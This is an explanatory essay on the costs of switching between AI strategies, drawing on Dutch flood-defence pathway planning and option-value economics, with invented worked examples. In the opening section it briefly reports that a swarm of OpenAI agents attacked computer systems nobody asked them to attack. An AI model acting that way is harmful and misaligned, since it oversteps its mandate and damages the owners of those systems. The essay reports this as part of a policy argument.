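# The Cost of Switching Between AI Strategies: Transfer Costs and Path Dependence

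## AI strategies as pathways, and what it means to switch between them

A strategy for advanced artificial intelligence is a course of policy that a company or government follows for some years. For example, a company might build stronger models as fast as its money allows, or a government might rely on companies' promises instead of law. A party that changes strategy bears the cost of the new course and an added cost from having started on the old one. By then it has built data centres, hired staff, published models or passed laws, and its rivals have advanced too. This added cost is called the transfer cost, a term from flood defence planning, and it depends a good deal on when the party switches.

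Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, changed course on slowing AI development within a few years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. But he now called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of agents from the rival company OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some other large AI companies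 had joined the call.

Anthropic then acted on it in a small way, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects that include alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

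This six-week pause put more at risk than the same delay would have in the spring of 2023, when Anthropic had only just put its first Claude model on sale. By the autumn of 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic also had more of a competitive position to lose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is a sizeable part of such a lead.

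### Policies with a sell-by date

The idea that policies eventually stop working, and that planners should identify a successor before then, comes from water management. People who plan dikes and reservoirs commit to structures that may last a century without knowing how far the sea will rise, how many people will live behind the dikes or what those people will want from the river. Specialists speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely each future is and how to value the results. An insurer who cannot tell which houses will burn faces a milder uncertainty because fire statistics give the odds, but nobody has such statistics for the Rhine delta in 2100 or for AI models two generations ahead.

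Conventional planning handles this badly. Planners usually optimise for the future they think most likely, or look for a fixed plan that does tolerably well in most of the futures they can imagine. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) point out that either kind of plan is likely to fail if events fall outside the imagined range. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that prediction under these conditions can also do harm by undermining trust in the experts who make it.

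Haasnoot and her colleagues propose instead a plan designed to change. It begins with a testable definition of success. For the Netherlands, they defined success as no floods for a hundred years and freshwater shortages no more often than about once in ten years, without harm to nature. For each available policy, the planners then work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting that standard. Those conditions are the policy's tipping point, and the moment they arrive is its sell-by date. The date varies by scenario and has to be only roughly right. An estimate such as "in about 50 years, at the earliest 40, at the latest 60" is good enough for planning.

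A pathway is a sequence of policies over time, in which a later policy replaces or adds to an earlier one when conditions change. Planners draw the possible pathways on a map like that of a metro. Each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations mark where planners can change to another policy. All routes on the map meet the same definition of success, but they differ in cost and side effects, which planners record on a scorecard beside the map.

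Haasnoot and colleagues give an example map that covers a hundred years and four possible actions, A to D. Current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, so planners then need another action. A and D would each last the whole century in every climate scenario. B would last about five years before planners had to switch again. C would also last the century, except in one unfavourable scenario, where they would have to switch to A, B or D. Whether C is a sensible choice therefore depends partly on how seriously planners take that scenario and how much switching costs. If switching is cheap, even planners who are worried about the scenario can start with C and wait. They should choose A or D at once if switching is very expensive.

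Planners can use such a map to see what to do now, what can wait, and what they must do now only to keep a later pathway open. They also choose signposts, which are the measurements to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which the next action starts.

The map also shows path dependence, which a list of policies would hide. Path dependence means that earlier choices change which later choices are available and what they cost. In the Dutch case, planners had two ways to protect the land around the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a sea dam. They could build higher dikes and let the lake rise with the sea, so that surplus water still drained out by gravity, or they could hold the lake at its present level and build very large pumps. The higher lake would also store water for dry summers. Once the country has chosen pumps and a fixed level, the fresh-water policies that need a higher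 lake are no longer available.

Haasnoot and colleagues present their Dutch plan as an illustration with many simplifying assumptions. They concede that short-term observations cannot prove a planning method right, since there is no parallel country with a different plan to compare against. Some writers on AI have still adopted the approach. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers borrow adaptive management from climate and environmental policy and keep collecting evidence about what AI systems can do. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and calls for policies that provide for revision and rollback from the outset, arguing that early interventions can set a course that is hard to correct with later regulation.

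The analogy with the Rhine delta is weak in three ways. An AI company may well speed up because a rival has slowed down, whereas sea-level rise does not depend on who builds dikes. Sell-by dates in the delta are also decades away, while the parties in AI argue over months. The Dutch estimated that existing arrangements would do for about 30 years, and improvements to them for another ten. Finally, AI has no agreed standard of success comparable to one water shortage in ten years, so people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a policy has reached its tipping point. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei in effect argued that the policy of building first and correcting afterwards is close to its sell-by date, because capabilities now grow faster than the means of controlling them. Despite these differences, the pathways map is still useful for AI, as is the habit of asking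 how hard it would be to switch strategies before adopting one.

### Three pairs of pathways

Three choices in AI policy lend themselves to this treatment, and in each of them travel is possible in both directions.

AI strategies differ first in the speed of development. Frontier development means building AI models that match or exceed the most capable in existence. As of December 2026, the leading companies do this iteratively. They build and deploy stronger models in steps, and correct the problems they find at each step. The opposite strategy is a pause, in which one company, one country or all of them halt frontier capability work. Pacing falls between the two and slows the growth of capability without stopping it. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so his company's postponed training run is a step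 towards pacing rather than a general halt.

Governments can leave safety to voluntary commitments, which companies may drop without legal penalty, or make it mandatory through binding rules backed by sanctions. One voluntary commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious federal bills for a mandatory regime were under consideration by 4 December, though none was yet law. The distinction between voluntary and mandatory regimes is not always clear. One of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's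 release, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect only formalise what the administration already does.

AI strategies also differ in who can obtain a finished model. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, or parameters, that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can also modify the model. Under restricted release, the developer offers the model only through a service it controls, or only to selected users. Both practices are common in December 2026, and open models are not far behind proprietary ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best proprietary models it compared as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of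 Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September, and reported that the US government had just debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

The three choices affect one another, as flood protection and water supply do in the IJsselmeer. A national pause needs an authority to enforce it, and voluntary commitments do not provide one. If a company pauses while open-weight models are three months behind, anyone will be able to download a model as good as its own in about three months.

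### What belongs on the bill

A transfer cost is the cost of moving from one pathway to another, beyond what the new policy would have cost if it had been chosen at the start. It is easy to confuse with a sunk cost, which is money already spent that cannot be recovered.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company plans a $10 billion data centre to train its next model. After spending $6 billion, with the halls half built, it decides to stop training. The company cannot recover the $6 billion whatever it does next, so that sum should not affect its decision. The halls are still useful, because chips that can train a model can also run existing models for paying customers. But to serve customers, the company has to install different networking for $500 million, and it opens three months late. The transfer cost is the $500 million plus the income lost during those three months, because the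 company would have avoided both if it had designed the building to serve customers from the start.

If the site were unsuitable for serving customers, the $6 billion would still be sunk, but the transfer cost would now include buying out the electricity contract and clearing the land. Unless the lender can demand early repayment when the building's purpose changes, the loans behind it don't affect the comparison, because the company must repay them either way. The size of a construction site alone is therefore poor evidence that a change of strategy would be expensive, since the cost also depends on what else the site can be used for.

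The same test applies to Anthropic's six-week delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. If so, the delay set the company back very little. Another commenter replied that faking such a public delay would invite an employee to expose it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, but the transfer of a hundred specialists is harder to explain as routine, and a company devoted to alignment from the start would not have had to move staff in this way.

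Lock-in occurs when path dependence becomes so strong that leaving a pathway is impossible or prohibitively difficult. A single step is irreversible if nobody can undo it afterwards, or only with sacrifices that nobody would accept. Lock-in and irreversibility often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, but it can still keep its next model private. Conversely, a government can become locked in through steps that were each reversible at the time, if each step gave a few more firms, workers and voters a reason to object to a change of course.

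Transfer costs in AI come in several kinds, and only some of them have a price in dollars.

- Money: refitting, penalties for broken contracts, severance pay, income lost during the changeover.
- Lost time, between the decision to switch and the day the new policy works. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three American bills, would take effect only after 18 months. A legislature that waits for an emergency before it votes still has those 18 months ahead of it.
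- Lost lead over rivals, which matters most to whoever switches alone. If every competitor slows down equally, this item disappears, and that is one reason why Amodei wants governments to require of other companies what Anthropic has taken on by itself.
- Political effort. Someone has to assemble a majority, and a new one if the first attempt fails. The SAFE AI Act has a single Republican backer, and the sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act was still in talks in December with the Republican who had co-led its original version.
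- Options that vanish, so that a later decision-maker finds a line missing from the map.

This last kind is the hardest to establish, because it concerns choices that nobody will get to make. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) discusses a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers and that Politico published in October 2026. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would end the political attention that might have led Congress to agree on something stronger. This is a forecast, and Congress could instead strengthen a weak law later. But if Hashim is right, the weak bill would have a cost that no budget records, because it would have kept a stronger law from reaching a vote.

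## How to calculate the cost of switching: a Dutch flood-defence example

Governments usually appraise a dike or dam over a period shorter than its lifetime. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, evaluates its projects over 30 years, although water works typically operate for more than 50. The cost of replacing or adapting the works afterwards falls on a later project, so planners don't consider it when choosing the first one. *Investments under non-stationarity* (Haasnoot, van Aalst and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to include that cost from the start. The 2013 pathways maps showed where planners could change from one policy to another but gave little help in estimating the cost of changing. The 2019 article adds a transfer cost at each of those points.

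### The formula

The calculation is an ordinary cost-benefit sum with one extra term. Planners add up the benefits of a pathway over the whole period, then subtract the cost of the first action, the cost of the transfer and the cost of the follow-up action. They discount every amount, which means that they count a euro due in the future as less than a euro today. The result is the pathway's net present value (NPV). For a pathway that changes from action 1 to action 2 in year $x$ and runs until year $T$, it can be written as:

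$$NPV=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{B_t}{(1+r)^t}-\left[\sum_{t=1}^{x-1}\frac{C_{1,t}}{(1+r)^t}+\frac{K_x}{(1+r)^x}+\sum_{t=x}^{T}\frac{C_{2,t}}{(1+r)^t}\right]$$

Here $B_t$ is the benefit in year $t$, mainly flood damage avoided, and $r$ is the discount rate. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of building and maintaining the two actions, and $K_x$ is the transfer cost. $K_x$ includes the cost of removing or altering the earlier works and any change in the follow-up action's price from the start to year $x$, so it can be negative if the follow-up has become cheaper.

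Planners repeat the calculation for each future they want to consider. They don't need to know how probable each future is, as they would with real options analysis, a related way of valuing flexibility.

### Four actions on the river Waal

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the formula on a simplified version of the Waal, a branch of the Rhine. Its dikes can cope with a flow of 14,000 cubic metres per second. Climate change raises the flow they must withstand to 20,000, over 80 years in a fast scenario and 100 years in a slow one. Planners can raise the dikes by half a metre (the low dike) or a metre (the high dike), or widen the riverbed on a small or large scale.

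Either the low dike or the small widening is enough for flows up to 17,000 cubic metres per second. The river reaches that flow in year 40 or year 50, depending on the scenario, and planners then need a second action. The four actions combine into six pathways.

| First action | Follow-up action | Extra cost of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| High dike | None | None |
| Large widening | None | None |
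| Low dike | High dike | Raising a dike twice costs more than raising it once |
| Low dike | Small widening | Moving the dike and many houses |
| Small widening | Large widening | Moving houses, at a lower cost |
| Small widening | Low dike | No houses to move |

Each extra cubic metre per second that the defences can carry avoids 0.75 units of damage, in an invented currency. Over the full rise of 6,000 cubic metres per second, this comes to 4,500 units, or about 56 a year in the fast scenario and 45 in the slow one. The benefits grow by 2% a year with the economy, and the discount rate is 3%. Widening the river costs more than raising a dike, but it also benefits nature. In the model, this benefit is worth 0.5% of the avoided damage for the small widening and 0.7% for the large one.

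Over 40 years nobody has to switch, and the low dike ranks first. The high dike and the large widening rank last because they provide capacity that is not yet needed. Over 80 years the best pathway is to widen the river slightly and add a low dike later.

The opposite order, with the low dike first and the small widening later, produces the same works but a lower net present value. A higher dike makes the land behind it safer, so people build there, and the new houses then justify more protection. Specialists call this the levee effect. When the river is widened decades later, the government has to move the dike, demolish the houses and rebuild them elsewhere. By then there are more houses, and each is worth more, unless the authorities have reserved the land. Planners who widen the river first spend more in the early years, but they take the land while it is emptier, and the later dike needs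 no extra space. If the calculation leaves out transfer costs, the two orders rank about equally.

In their article, Haasnoot and colleagues describe how the transfer costs behave, but they don't state the amounts and refer readers to a supplement for the details. An invented example shows how much the growth of these costs matters. Suppose clearing the land would cost 100 units today. If that cost grows by 2% a year, along with the economy, the bill in year 40 is 221 units, which is worth 68 today at a 3% discount rate, so postponing the work appears to save money. But if the number of houses also grows by 2% a year, the bill is 488 units, worth 149 today. Delay makes a transfer more expensive in present value whenever its cost grows faster than the discount rate.

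### How firm the ranking is

The winning pathway ranks first because of some debatable assumptions. If planners leave out the ecological benefits, the low dike becomes the preferred first step. For the small widening, those benefits were only half a per cent of the avoided damage, so the winning pathway's lead must be small. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that such values are hard to quantify and that including them may be a political choice.

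The ranking also depends on the discount rate. If planners raise it and leave economic growth at 2%, the low dike followed by the high dike ranks first, because transfer costs and benefits far in the future both shrink in present value. At 5%, the bill of 221 units in year 40 is worth only 31 today. Changing the discount and growth rates together, as the World Bank recommends, alters the values but not the order. Faster growth alone also preserves the order, though it widens the gap between pathways with transfer costs and those without.

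The speed of climate change affects how some of the lower-ranked strategies compare. Starting with a low dike and widening the river later does worse than widening the river twice if climate change is slow, and equally well if it is fast.

In this example, pathways built in stages do better than those built all at once. But Haasnoot and colleagues note that the money or political support may be gone when the second stage is due, which is a reason to build everything at once. Stakeholders in New Zealand preferred a larger measure immediately, even at the risk of overinvestment, because they did not trust the authorities to take the later steps. Someone who doubts that Congress would return to AI after passing a weak law could argue for a strong one on the same grounds.

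### The Maeslant barrier

The Waal example is stylised, but the Netherlands may face a real transfer at the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from the sea. The country built it in the 1990s for €450 million. If the sea rises faster than the designers expected, the barrier may have to close so often that it obstructs the harbour, which would end its useful life about 25 years early. Replacing it would cost about €956 million, including €10 million to dismantle the old barrier.

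Only part of the €956 million is a transfer cost. Most of it would pay for a new barrier, and a country that had planned for higher seas from the start would also have paid for stronger defences. The €450 million is a sunk cost. The dismantling is a transfer cost, and so are any disruption to shipping during the changeover and any increase in the price of the stronger barrier since the 1990s. Haasnoot and colleagues cite the case as evidence that transfer costs can be considerable, which may well be true, but the two totals alone don't establish how large the transfer cost is.

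### Applying the sum to AI

An AI company could use much of this calculation unchanged. It can estimate the cost of refitting a data centre or ending a contract, and enter the total as $K_x$. But if it assesses its strategy only up to its next model release, it will find no transfer costs, just as the Dutch planners find none within 40 years. Other parts of the formula fit AI less well.

The transfer cost is one of them, because it depends on how rivals react. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. To calculate the cost of a switch, a planner would therefore need a separate $K_x$ for each way rivals might respond.

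The date of the switch, $x$, is also harder to set, because AI has no agreed tipping point. Mengesha points to experiments on climate cooperation in which players have to invest together to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players were unsure where the threshold lay or what would happen if they crossed it, their investment collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Uncertainty about the tipping point makes the calculation less precise, and if AI companies behave like these players, it may also stop them from paying for the switch at all.

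Delay may also reduce benefits. All six Waal pathways end with the same protection, so a late switch costs more but still works. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that late intervention in AI may no longer be effective, and compares it to closing borders after a disease has spread. In that case, a planner who counted only the rise in $K_x$ would underestimate the cost of waiting, because $B_t$ would fall too. But acting early can also create transfer costs. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the EU's AI Act as an important step but cautions that such efforts may be premature and could tie institutions to a course that does not match how AI develops.

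The discount rate has almost no effect in AI, although it could change which option was best on the Waal. At 3% a year, delaying a cost by six months reduces its present value by about 1.5%. The time it takes to prepare the next policy matters far more. The AI Act, for example, took over three years to pass.

Finally, many of the costs have no market price, such as a lost lead over rivals or a law that never reaches a vote. A planner can partly get around this by working out how large such a loss would have to be to change the ranking of two strategies, then asking whether the real loss is plausibly that large. This still takes judgement, but it is easier than naming an exact price.

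### Deep-uncertainty planning for AI

No published study appears to have priced a transfer between AI strategies. The nearest formal treatment is *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), which concerns the way an organisation combines people and AI systems in its work. It measures a policy by its expected performance over time, minus the cost of each reorganisation:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t w_t-\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\kappa_t\right]$$

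In this simplified notation, $w_t$ is performance in period $t$, which depends on the state of affairs and the arrangement in place. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later periods, and $\kappa_t$ is the cost of switching from the previous arrangement, which is zero if the arrangement stays the same. Two organisations in otherwise identical circumstances may therefore have different best choices because they inherited different arrangements. The same could hold for two AI companies. But calculating the expected value in the formula requires probabilities, which planners lack under deep uncertainty.

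Most other work tests policies against several imagined futures but does not calculate the cost of switching between policies. The British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* for such tests, and departments had already used its earlier scenarios in this way. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, then identified twenty policy options for Europe that perform well in all five, and assessed how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each one is. Those criteria leave out the cost of abandoning an option later. Testing options one at a time can also miss the effect of their order, which accounted for the whole difference between the two Waal pathways that ended with the same works.

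In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks advocates of a policy to write out a plausible course of events in which the policy improves matters. The group thinks many proposals would run into difficulties at this step. Writing the scenario could expose a transfer cost that a general argument hides, such as a law arriving 18 months after the emergency.

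Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have taken two other approaches. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop at which 12 participants imagined themselves in a desirable 2045 and used historical cases to work out how society could have got there. The workshop was a pilot, and its organisers recommend more detailed scenarios and a wider range of participants next time. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States try to avoid strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI and keep as many long-term options as possible, whatever course the technology takes.

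Mengesha comes closest to the Dutch method. He recommends robust decision making, in which analysts test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to see where it fails. He thinks the AI companies' safety policies have clear internal triggers but lack "pre-committed adaptation pathways", which would set out in advance what several parties do when something goes wrong. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would include the threshold for action, the action itself and the resources set aside for it. A party that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

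*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares four American, Chinese and European frameworks and finds that all of them allow for revision, but none specifies what information would trigger it. The paper does not consider this necessarily a defect, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. Mengesha concedes part of the point, since a badly set trigger either raises false alarms, which erode its credibility, or lets harm build up unnoticed. Companies also have a reason to resist specific triggers, because ambiguity helps them in dealings with regulators and competitors. Even so, filed plans would give a planner some evidence of how rivals intend to respond, which is needed to estimate what it would cost a company to change course alone.

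## The value of keeping an option open

The Dutch planners valued each pathway separately in a fast and a slow climate scenario. Their calculation does not include the value of waiting to learn which scenario they were in. Waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and information that could change it will arrive later, because only a party that has not yet committed can make full use of that information. Economists call this the quasi-option value. They added "quasi" because "option value" already referred to a different amount, which depends on how much people dislike risk and can be negative.

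### Wild land and a ring road

Two papers introduced the idea in 1974. In one of them, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who can preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, but better estimates will come with time. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more has a stronger reason to postpone development than one who expects to learn nothing. This holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

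Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a more concrete case, a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its average and choose the best plan for that average. Henry proved that people who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. This is because by the next decision the forest will have turned out to be either precious or ordinary, rather than average, and a planner who has kept it can act accordingly. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that generations of analysts, himself included, had used averages in this way.

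### A two-period example

Suppose a government has to decide whether to scale up a new technology. The numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple there are two periods and no discounting. The technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it brings a gain of 10 in each period of use. Otherwise it is dangerous and causes a loss of 30 in each period of use. After the first period everyone learns whether it is safe, even if the government has not scaled up.

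If the government scales up now, its expected gain in the first period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. In the second period, it gains another 10 if the technology has proved safe. If the technology has proved dangerous, the government can undo the scale-up at a cost of $K$, the transfer cost of leaving this pathway. $K$ need not exceed 30 in the calculation, because if undoing the scale-up cost more than that, the government would do better to leave the technology in place and bear the loss.

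If the government waits, it earns nothing in the first period and scales up in the second only if the technology is safe.

| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up now, undo if dangerous | 20 | −30 − K | 10 − 0.2K |
| Scale up now, with no way to undo it | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then scale up | 10 | −30 | 2 |

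Scaling up now is the better choice only if the switching cost $K$ is below 10. Waiting is worth 8, while scaling up now is worth 9 if $K$ is 5 and 6 if $K$ is 20, even though the technology is equally dangerous in both cases.

Now suppose that the government cannot undo the scale-up at all. Scaling up now is then worth 4. A government that waited but learned nothing would still scale up in the second period, since the average result is positive, and would expect 2. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with information and waiting without it:

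$$QOV=\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\theta)]-\max(0,\mathbb{E}[\theta])=8-2=6$$

Here $\theta$ is the technology's payoff in the second period, either 10 or −30. The first term is the value of learning $\theta$ before choosing, and the second is the value of choosing based only on its average. The first is never smaller than the second, because an informed government can still do whatever an uninformed one would have done.

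A planner who relied on averages, as Henry described, would wrongly compare 4 with 2 instead of 8 and scale up at once.

### How to use the number

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, an imaginary charge that would lead a planner who ignores future information to the right decision. In the example, a tax of 6 lowers the value of scaling up from 4 to −2, below the 2 that this planner expects from waiting.

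Waiting can be the wrong choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the safe technology brought 20 a period instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 6, but scaling up irreversibly would be worth 20 and waiting only 16. Arrow and Fisher had written that an irreversible action may well be worth taking, and that irreversibility only reduces the benefits to be weighed against the costs. Fisher and Hanemann repeated the point because the economist A. Myrick Freeman had confused the quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative.

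They did agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate the quasi-option value separately and then add it to an appraisal. An analysis that allows for the coming information already includes it. An advocate of an AI pause who calculated that waiting was worth 8 and then added 6 for the option would count the same benefit twice.

Michael Hanemann later generalized the theory in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), which examined how option value relates to the value of information. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) explain in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that he defines option value as the value of information to someone who has not yet developed the land. The same information is worth nothing to someone who has already developed it, because they have no decision left to improve.

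If the government can undo the scale-up at a cost $K$, information has some value whether it waits or scales up. In the example, information adds 6 to the value of waiting and $6 - 0.2K$ to the value of scaling up. The difference, $0.2K$, is the cost of undoing the scale-up multiplied by the chance of having to undo it. The government has to weigh this against the 2 it can expect to gain by using the technology in the first period. The threshold is therefore a $K$ of 10, and a low transfer cost weakens the argument for waiting even if the danger is serious.

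Hanemann also found that some of his conclusions change when development is a matter of degree. This makes no difference in the example, because half the scale would bring half the gains and half the losses, so the best choice is always all or nothing. But AI companies choose between many sizes of model and many speeds of release, and the first steps may be worth much more than the later ones, in which case an intermediate scale could be best.

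### Options in business investment

Economists who study companies reached a similar result with a different method. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Pindyck noted that most investment is largely irreversible but that firms can delay it to get more information about prices and costs. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), he and Avinash Dixit compared the chance to invest to a financial option, the right but not the duty to buy something later at a set price. This approach is known as real options. A firm that invests gives up its option to wait, so it should count the value of that option as part of the cost of investing.

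Dixit and Pindyck's standard example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today. From next year the price will be either 100 or 300 permanently, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10%. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows that building today has an expected net gain of 600, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected gain of 773 in today's money. The option to wait is therefore worth 173, and the firm should postpone the project even though it would expect to profit by building today.

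The quasi-option value of the same factory is 227, so the two measures differ. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were formally equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof, and Fisher conceded the point in 2005. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better off a party is if it may wait than if it must act now or never. For the irreversible technology above, that is 8 − 4 = 4, while the quasi-option value is 6. The difference of 2 is what the government would lose by starting a period late if it learned nothing by waiting.

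Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a decision rule for each measure. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the party should wait. A party using the quasi-option value must first add the simple option value, which is the value of being able to start later even without new information, and then compare the total with the value of acting now. In the example, the simple option value is 2, and the total of 8 exceeds the 4 from acting now, so the party should wait. Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck rule more straightforward, but thinks the quasi-option value is more informative about the trade-off because it isolates the gain from learning. That is useful in arguments about AI, where people may agree on the danger but disagree about how much anyone would learn during a delay.

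Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, has applied both theories to AI, but to choosing which tasks to automate rather than choosing a strategy. Li argues that a system built to maximise an expected result will commit too early to irreversible actions, such as a large trade or a course of chemotherapy.

### When a late start is costly too

So far, the government that waits has lost only the first period's income. Starting late may also cost more than starting at once would have, because engineers may have left for other work, suppliers sold their capacity to someone else, or a rival taken the market. This extra cost, $R$, is also a transfer cost, for a move in the opposite direction.

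The government pays $R$ only if the technology proves safe, so waiting is now worth 8 − 0.8R. Scaling up now is the better choice if

$$10-0.2K>8-0.8R,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad K<10+4R$$

Each unit of $R$ raises the threshold by four, because the technology is four times as likely to be safe as to be dangerous. If $R$ is 2, the government should scale up now unless undoing it would cost more than 18. If $R$ is 5, waiting and an irreversible scale-up are both worth 4. If $R$ is above 5, the government should scale up at once, however hard that is to undo, although this gives up an option of some value.

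An argument for waiting because scaling up is irreversible therefore also needs an estimate of $R$. For an AI company that waits alone, $R$ includes the lost lead over rivals. In a joint delay, $R$ shrinks to the cost of restarting the work, which depends on whether a paused industry can restart. So the same facts about a technology can favour a joint delay and count against a delay by one company.

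### The same argument about climate policy

Climate economists argued about this in the 1990s. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for about a century, and researchers could expect to know more about the damage later, so the theory of Arrow, Fisher and Henry seemed to favour larger immediate cuts in emissions. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that prevention can be irreversible too. A country that replaces its coal plants early cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to emit less now, to avoid permanent harm, but also to spend less on pollution control now, to avoid wasting money. The permanent harm corresponds to $K$ in the example, and the wasted equipment to $R$.

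The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described the same balance in 1995. Cutting emissions rapidly risks scrapping equipment early and needlessly, but waiting risks having to cut faster later and scrap even more. Numerical models have given conflicting results on which risk is greater. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad found that a temporary carbon tax might do better than a permanent one because it preserves more flexibility. Such a tax may lower $R$ without giving up on prevention, but only if people believe it will end when the evidence changes.

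Ulph and Ulph (1997) raised a more technical objection. In 1980, Larry Epstein had identified general conditions sufficient to determine whether the prospect of learning favours caution. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet them, so economists could not use Epstein's results to tell whether the prospect of learning justified larger or smaller emissions cuts today. They proposed a different condition.

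Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention. They imagined two economies that use the same possibly toxic product and face the same risk, but only one expects research to reveal more about the damage. That economy has a reason to delay cutting back, since it can later decide how much to cut based on what the research finds. But because its behaviour will depend on those findings, its future is also more variable, and cautious people prepare for that by cutting back now.

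Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues found that better science leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles, and prudence is the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain. With $v$ for the satisfaction that people get from consumption, the condition is:

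$$-\frac{v'''}{v''}>2\left(-\frac{v''}{v'}\right)$$

Economists often use a family of functions in which a single number $\gamma$ measures relative risk aversion. For these functions, the condition holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1, which means that a 10% rise in consumption adds more satisfaction for a rich person than for a poor one. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions quite restrictive but plausible. The result is basically the same whether or not the harm is irreversible, so irreversibility matters less to arguments for precaution than people who cite it may think.

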